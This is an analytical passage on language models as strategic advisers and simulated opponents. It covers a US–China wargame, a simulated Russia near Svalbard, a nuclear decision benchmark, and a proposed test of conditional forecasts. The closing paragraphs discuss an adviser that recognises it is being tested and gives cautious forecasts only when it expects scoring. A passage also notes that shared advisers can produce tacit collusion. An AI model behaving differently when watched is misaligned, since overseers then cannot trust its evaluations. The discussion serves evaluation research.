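Whether people defer to a model matters less if experts would recommend the same thing. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared experts and models in a wargame. In the game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a fictional crisis in which an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended when the ships should fire and how to use a new AI-controlled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams then recommended how to respond.

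GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all very old models now, played the same game separately. In the main comparison, each model wrote a discussion among six imagined experts and then gave the team's choices. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. "About as often" means only that the difference from the 48 human teams was not statistically significant, which is a weak form of agreement. In the results Lamparth and colleagues published for the first 107 experts, the number of matching actions was 13 for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4.

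On the remaining actions, the models were sometimes more cautious than the experts and sometimes less. All three were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon choose targets while people decided when to fire. GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalation. The first priority was to protect American lives, and the model may have given that more weight.

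Like the experts, the models changed their recommendations depending on whether China tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Descriptions of the advisers had much less effect. Lamparth and colleagues described every adviser on a team as a strict pacifist in one test and as an aggressive sociopath in another, and found no statistically significant difference in the team's choices.

A model asked to imitate a particular foreign leader might therefore make much the same decisions for a cautious leader as for a reckless one. This evidence is indirect, because the test varied the American team and not the Chinese side. However, the newer models in Payne's crisis games also kept their own style whichever leader they played.

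The imagined experts rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. An official who read such a transcript could mistake one model's opinion for a consensus of six advisers. The experiment doesn't show whose advice was better, because the game had no correct answer and nobody scored predictions of China's behaviour.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of American MBA students rather than experts. The models and students received the same materials in four exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of first-round decisions and 16–33% of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so second-round agreement was close to the 17–33% expected by chance.

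But this does not mean that the models adapted badly to events. The students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas each model had to choose for both rounds in a single answer. Each model also chose for all the governments in the exercise, so it had no independent opponent to predict.

Solopova and colleagues also report that the models' explanations contained little adversarial reasoning. However, the label the researchers used most often, for stability and de-escalation, included deterrence and signals to adversaries, so they may have counted some adversarial reasoning under it.

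### A simulated Russia near Svalbard

Planners can also have a model play the opponent, so they can try a move and see a reply. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries had to respond to a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. A model that Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0" played Russia. Its prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and penalised escalation.

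The simulated Russia was good at creating dilemmas for the allies. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. Some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others wanted restraint to avoid losing the public argument. The model also invented a legal justification for the Russian presence, and the allies disagreed about how to answer it. Planners therefore learned where the alliance might divide, which is useful even if the real Russia would have acted differently.

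The exercise was much less useful as a forecast. The model varied its methods in response to NATO, but participants felt it sometimes increased the pressure regardless of what they did. It never made a nuclear threat or a sudden, disproportionate move. Russia specialists who reviewed the game thought real Russian leaders would be more volatile and more willing to take risks. The model also made factual errors. For example, it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

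Planners can't compare their options against an opponent like this. If the pressure rises by the same amount after a boarding as after a diplomatic protest, boarding seems to carry no extra risk. In the earlier example, an opponent that never retaliates sharply would make p look close to zero and pressing look worth almost 10.

Some of these weaknesses came from the prompt, which encouraged caution by penalising escalation and raised the weight of Russia's defence ministry by only 0.1 when NATO used force. A different design could produce the opposite error, as the frequent nuclear threats in Payne's games suggest. Nobody knows what Russia would really have done, so the reviewers could judge only whether its simulated behaviour was plausible.

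The model's explanations didn't help much with that judgement because they described what a move achieved, but not which alternatives the model had considered or why it had rejected them. A real adversary wouldn't explain itself either, but after the game, planners need to know whether the model held back because it expected NATO to retaliate or because its prompt discouraged escalation.

### Simulated attackers in cybersecurity

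Security teams have a similar problem when they use models to simulate attackers. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two games that researchers use to represent cyberattacks: a single-round zero-sum game and a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompts were in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese or Mandarin Chinese, and told each agent that it was cooperative or selfish.

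The language affected the results even though the payoffs stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair of cooperative Claude agents received the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other four languages. Assigned personalities also affected the results, unlike in the US–China wargame. This may be because Proverbio and colleagues told each agent what its own personality was, whereas Lamparth and colleagues described the members of an imagined team.

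A security team could therefore get a different assessment of the same attacker by writing its prompt in another language. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the prompts mentioned computers or attackers, and the prisoner's dilemma prompt was about two people under arrest. The researchers also asked the models only for their own choice, not for a prediction of their opponent's move.

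### Provocation, pre-emption and exploitation

An adviser that puts the risk of retaliation at 10% when it is 50% can recommend a provocative move that it would have rejected with an accurate forecast. Claude made a similar error in Payne's games when it expected GPT-5.2 to remain restrained near a deadline.

Overestimating a rival's hostility can lead to pre-emption, attacking first to forestall an expected attack. Suppose striking first loses 20 points, while waiting loses 50 if the rival attacks and nothing if it doesn't. Striking first is then better only if the probability of an attack is above 40%. An adviser that estimates the probability at 60% expects waiting to lose 30 points on average, so it recommends the strike. If the probability is really 10%, waiting would have lost only 5 points on average.

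A pre-emptive strike also hides the mistake, because nobody can then find out whether the rival would have attacked. The rival's counterattack looks like proof that it was hostile all along.

A rival that learns an adviser's habits can exploit them. Suppose a company can guard one of two servers each day and an attacker can target one. If the company chooses at random, the attacker finds an unguarded server half the time. If an adviser recommends guarding the first server on 80% of days, an attacker who notices can always target the second and succeed 80% of the time. The advice may have been right at first, if the attacker preferred the first server before noticing the pattern.

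In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's opponents came to rely on its restraint and escalated against it. A rival may not need to observe such a pattern. If an adviser runs on a commercial model, the rival can describe the same situation to the same model and see what it recommends. The answers vary with the wording and from one run to the next, but they could still reveal a general leaning. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) warns that an advisory system built only from GPT models would concentrate one set of geopolitical assumptions, and suggests combining different models.

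### Accurate forecasts and human mistakes

Better anticipation helps the person who receives the advice, but it can harm others. If the true risk of retaliation is 10%, an accurate adviser will recommend pressing the rival, and the rival may have to give up something it had a right to keep. Better anticipation can also help someone deceive a rival, or help competing firms keep their prices high.

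Collusion could also arise through advice that people are free to ignore. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) considers an algorithm that advises several competitors at once. If they all follow its advice, their decisions may become coordinated without any agreement between them.

People may also disrupt such coordination. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let participants representing firms either hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm capable of collusion or receive its recommendations, which they could override. Prices were lower in both cases than when people set them without the algorithm. The algorithm was not a language model, and a more persuasive adviser might have had a different effect.

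The alternative to a model is often a human adviser, who can also misjudge an opponent. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Models may sometimes be better than people at anticipating an opponent, as GPT-5 seemed to be in rock-paper-scissors. But neither the US–China wargame nor the Svalbard exercise compared how accurately experts and a model forecast the same opponent's replies, so it is unclear which would make fewer mistakes in a crisis. Even if both were wrong equally often, the consequences could differ, because human advisers with different backgrounds are likely to make different mistakes, while copies of one model may all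 make the same one, so asking another copy for a second opinion would do little to reveal it.

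## Testing an adviser before relying on it

An organisation can test a model before taking strategic advice from it. A useful test would catch errors that lead to needless provocation or pre-emption, such as putting the risk of retaliation at 10% when it is 50%. Most existing tests can't catch these errors, because they record what a model recommends but not what it expects the other side to do.

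### What existing tests measure

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the analysis those humans read. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, therefore built *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They announced it in December 2026. Two experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, drawing on research about past crises. Each scenario describes a decision facing one state, and the model must recommend an action from a fixed list.

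| Type of decision | Scenarios | Possible recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 76 | No escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force |
| Whether to join an arms control agreement | 25 | Cooperate or not |
| How to respond to another state's nuclear programme | 25 | No, middle or high intervention |
| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 25 | Seek them or not |

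Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues varied which country received the advice. In some versions of the escalation scenarios, they added statements that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order. The prompts have no correct answers, so the researchers counted how often each model chose each option.

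In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58%), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%). Claude never recommended nuclear use.

A model's caution in a crisis did not carry over to other decisions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. The models hardly differed on seeking nuclear weapons, which all of them advised against at least 99% of the time.

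The models often changed their advice when the researchers repeated the same escalation prompt.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

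A single answer is therefore a poor guide to what a model tends to recommend. But Gemini's results show that a model can be consistent without being safe.

Other tests check whether a model's answers follow rules. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on the legal and doctrinal requirements that govern military operations. Such a test can reveal that an adviser might recommend something unlawful, but an adviser that passes could still recommend a lawful move that provokes a war.

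### What a recommendation reveals about foresight

A recommendation for a fixed scenario reveals very little about whether the model anticipated the adversary's response. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to press a rival, holding back was the better choice whenever the probability of retaliation was above 20%. An adviser that estimates this probability at 25% therefore gives the same recommendation as one that estimates it at 95%, and so does one that avoids confrontation without considering the rival at all. In a real crisis, nobody knows the exact threshold, because the outcomes have no agreed values.

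A forceful recommendation does not show how the model predicts the rival will respond. A model might recommend a nuclear threat because it predicts that the rival will back down, or because it predicts retaliation but rates retreat as worse.

The fixed options also exclude some of the advice that depends most on the other side's reply, such as an offer to cooperate if the rival does too. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. In arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. This suggests that they sometimes take the other side's behaviour into account, though they could also propose conditional offers simply because such offers are common in diplomacy.

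Researchers can learn more from how a model's advice changes than from the advice itself. If they changed only the rival's ability to retaliate and the model became more cautious, it would probably be because the model had considered retaliation. The benchmark instead varied the state receiving the advice. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That gap could reflect what the models had learned about each country's own policies. In the sample with the extra option, for example, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

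The benchmark is still useful for finding unstable advice and differences between models. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating prompts, shuffling the options and varying the country, but cautions that even a test with all these checks would not show that a model is ready to inform national security decisions.

### Wargames and the demand for a safety case

A wargame tests an adviser more fully than a fixed question does because another player responds to its moves. In an open-ended wargame, players describe their moves in their own words and an adjudicator decides what happens. Language models can do both jobs, which worries Matlin and Riedl (2026) in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* because a model's text then determines both what an actor attempts and what happens in the simulated world. For example, a model that wrongly expects a rival to yield could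 play the rival as yielding and then rule that the demand succeeded, and nothing in the game would correct the mistake.

Matlin and Riedl name five ways in which such games can fail. In ordinary terms, they mean roughly the following:

- **Decision laundering:** a choice gains authority because it appears to come from a neutral exercise.
- **Adjudication opacity:** nobody can trace why a move succeeded or failed.
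- **Role collapse:** a model stops playing its assigned actor and falls back on its usual behaviour. The models in the US–China wargame came close to this when they gave similar advice as pacifists and as sociopaths.
- **Escalation through adjudication:** the adjudicator's rulings intensify the conflict beyond what the players chose.
- **Failure of strategic imagination:** the game omits moves that a real adversary might make. The simulated Russia in Wolfe's Svalbard exercise, for instance, never did anything sudden and disproportionate.

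They argue that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for advice on routine price negotiations would therefore not cover advice in a military crisis. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases.

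*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, and that AI models that give advice should meet the same risk thresholds as other defence systems.

Matlin and Riedl argue that open-ended wargames should be used today to stress-test models that might influence decisions. The games can expose failures, but they can't establish that a model is safe, because an adviser that sometimes causes disasters can still get through many games without one. An adviser with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in each game would get through 300 games without one about 5% of the time. With a 13% chance in each game, it would be about as likely to get through 21 games, the number in Payne's tournament. Games without a disaster are also evidence only about opponents and scenarios like those tested.

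### The case for many cheap simulations

The main argument for using models in wargames is that they let planners explore far more scenarios. Expert wargames need many people for hours or days, so planners may see each crisis unfold only once or twice. Elbaum and Panter note that models allow many more simulations than people could play without them. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes wargames as a place where new ideas emerge and analysts examine their assumptions, and cheaper games would let more people take part.

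This argument is strongest when people treat the results as ideas to check. If one simulation in a thousand contains a plausible reply that the planners had overlooked, that simulation is useful, whatever the reply's real probability. The Svalbard exercise was useful in this way because it showed where the allies might disagree.

The argument is much weaker when people treat simulation results as real-world frequencies. Suppose a simulated rival retaliates 10% of the time and the real one would retaliate 50% of the time. Running the simulation 10,000 times gives an estimate of 10% with a typical sampling error of only 0.3 percentage points. The estimate is still 40 points too low, and its precision may make planners trust it more.

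Panda and Reddie have a more fundamental objection. They see wargaming as a way to study how people think under strategic conditions, so games played entirely by models can teach researchers about models but little about a nuclear conflict that people control. This is a good reason not to use such games to predict human leaders, but it doesn't apply to testing an AI adviser, where the tester wants to know how the model behaves.

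Matlin and Riedl's demand for a safety case is harder to apply to brainstorming. A list of scenarios can influence policy through what it leaves out, so it arguably needs a safety case too. But human wargames also leave things out and inform policy without one. A full safety case seems most justified when officials would act on a model's ranking of options or its estimate of a risk, and least justified when they use the model only to add to a list they have already made.

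### A test of conditional forecasts

A better test would be to ask the adviser what the opponent will do after each available option, then check whether it was right. Researchers have used most parts of this test separately. Payne collected forecasts before each move, Xie and colleagues scored forecasts against known probabilities, and Tran and Yu forced price cuts in copies of a market. The table shows what each part would add.

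| Step | What it detects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the probability of each reply to every option | Forecasts that ignore the adviser's own move, and serious risks that are not the likeliest outcome | Testers must define the possible replies in advance |
| Score the forecasts against what opponents do | Estimates of retaliation that are too high or too low | Many repetitions, because one reply says little about a probability |
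| Change the opponent | Advice that works against only one kind of rival | Building or recruiting varied opponents |
| Change the deadline | Forecasts that assume past restraint will continue | Twice as many runs for two deadlines |
| Compare matched runs that differ only in the move by the adviser's side | Whether the move caused the reply | A game that testers can copy and restart |

Matched runs matter because ordinary play shows only the reply to the option someone chose. Suppose a rival retaliates 50% of the time when pressed and 5% of the time otherwise. An adviser that extrapolates from a calm history predicts 10% in both cases. Its squared error is (0.10 − 0.50)² = 0.16 for pressing and (0.10 − 0.05)² = 0.0025 for holding back.

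If the government holds back 95% of the time, the average error in ordinary play is only about 0.01. If testers try both options equally often, it is about 0.08. The mistake is hard to see in ordinary play because the government so rarely presses. The matched runs would also show that pressing raises the risk by 45 percentage points, whereas the adviser's forecasts imply that it makes no difference.

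Estimating that difference takes many runs. With 30 runs per option, the typical error is about 10 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 5. Testing four options against three opponents under two deadlines, with 30 runs of each combination, would take 720 runs from a single starting position. The agents in *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), which tested low-cost models on a new strategy game, made 30 to 136 model calls per game. At that rate, 720 runs would take roughly 22,000 to 98,000 calls.

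This is practical when software plays the opponent, but not when experts do. The US–China wargame, for instance, needed more than a hundred national security experts. People also can't return to an earlier position and forget what happened, so testers would have to randomly assign different groups to different moves. A reasonable compromise is to test widely against software and use people for the few positions where a mistake would do the most harm.

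The choice of opponents can greatly change the result. One agent in *Legal Is Not Good* won all 50 of its games against random play, 64% against a program that looked ahead and 40% against a program that followed fixed rules. Another won 80% of its games against random play but none against the rule-following program. Testers should therefore include opponents that don't run on the adviser's own model, and at least one that can learn the adviser's habits over several games and exploit them. If an opponent is a program with known rules, testers can also calculate the exact probability of each reply instead of estimating it from repeated runs.

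A test of a deadline's effect must vary only the deadline. In Payne's crisis games, the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. The opponent must also have a reason to respond to the deadline. If the opponent were a program that ignores it, an adviser that predicted a desperate last move would be wrong, and would lose marks for the foresight the test was meant to find.

Asking for forecasts can change what a model does, as it did with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes. Testers should repeat some runs without asking for them. If the advice gets worse without forecasts, users should always ask for forecasts along with advice. If the forecasts are accurate but the advice doesn't fit them, better forecasting won't solve the problem.

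The results could form part of a safety case, which would also have to specify how accurate the forecasts need to be. The more harmful the retaliation would be, the more precise the estimate of its risk needs to be. Thirty runs can distinguish a 10% risk from a 50% risk, but not a 0.5% risk from a 2% one. For the rarest and worst outcomes, there may be no practical test that is precise enough, and the safety case would have to rely on limits to what the adviser is allowed to recommend.

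### Why the opponent has to react

A model can do extremely well in a test where no opponent reacts and still be poor at anticipating one who does. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 cyber test, for example, had no active defenders, so success in it shows that a model can find and exploit weaknesses but doesn't show whether it can anticipate a defender's response.

Breaking into an undefended network doesn't show how the model would handle a defender who notices the intrusion and disconnects machines, changes passwords or plants false information. An attacker that foresees these responses, and so moves slowly and keeps a second way in, would succeed there, but so would one that doesn't foresee them and triggers every alarm. Failure would be more informative, since a model that can't break into an undefended network is unlikely to break into a defended one.

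The same limitation applies to advice. In Touchent's experiment, each model recommended one action after a fixed history, and the game ended there. This isolates the effect of language well because nothing else changes, but a model that misjudged the opponent would never have encountered the consequences.

The test needs an opponent that reacts, but a simulated one may not react realistically. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies that simulated people with language models, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone to validate their simulations. *GPS-Bench* instead compares simulated actors and consequences with the historical policy record. This is a useful check on an opponent's behaviour, but the record contains only the reply to the move a government made, and the model may have been trained on accounts of how the episode ended. Using events from after the model's training would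 avoid the second problem but not the first.

The adviser may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises this problem in judgements about war. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluations must allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. An adviser that predicts opponents well might also predict its testers well, and could give cautious forecasts only when it expects someone to score them. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by mixing test positions into ordinary work, and can then compare the adviser's forecasts in the two settings. In real cases, though, they will see only the opponent's reply to the option someone chose.
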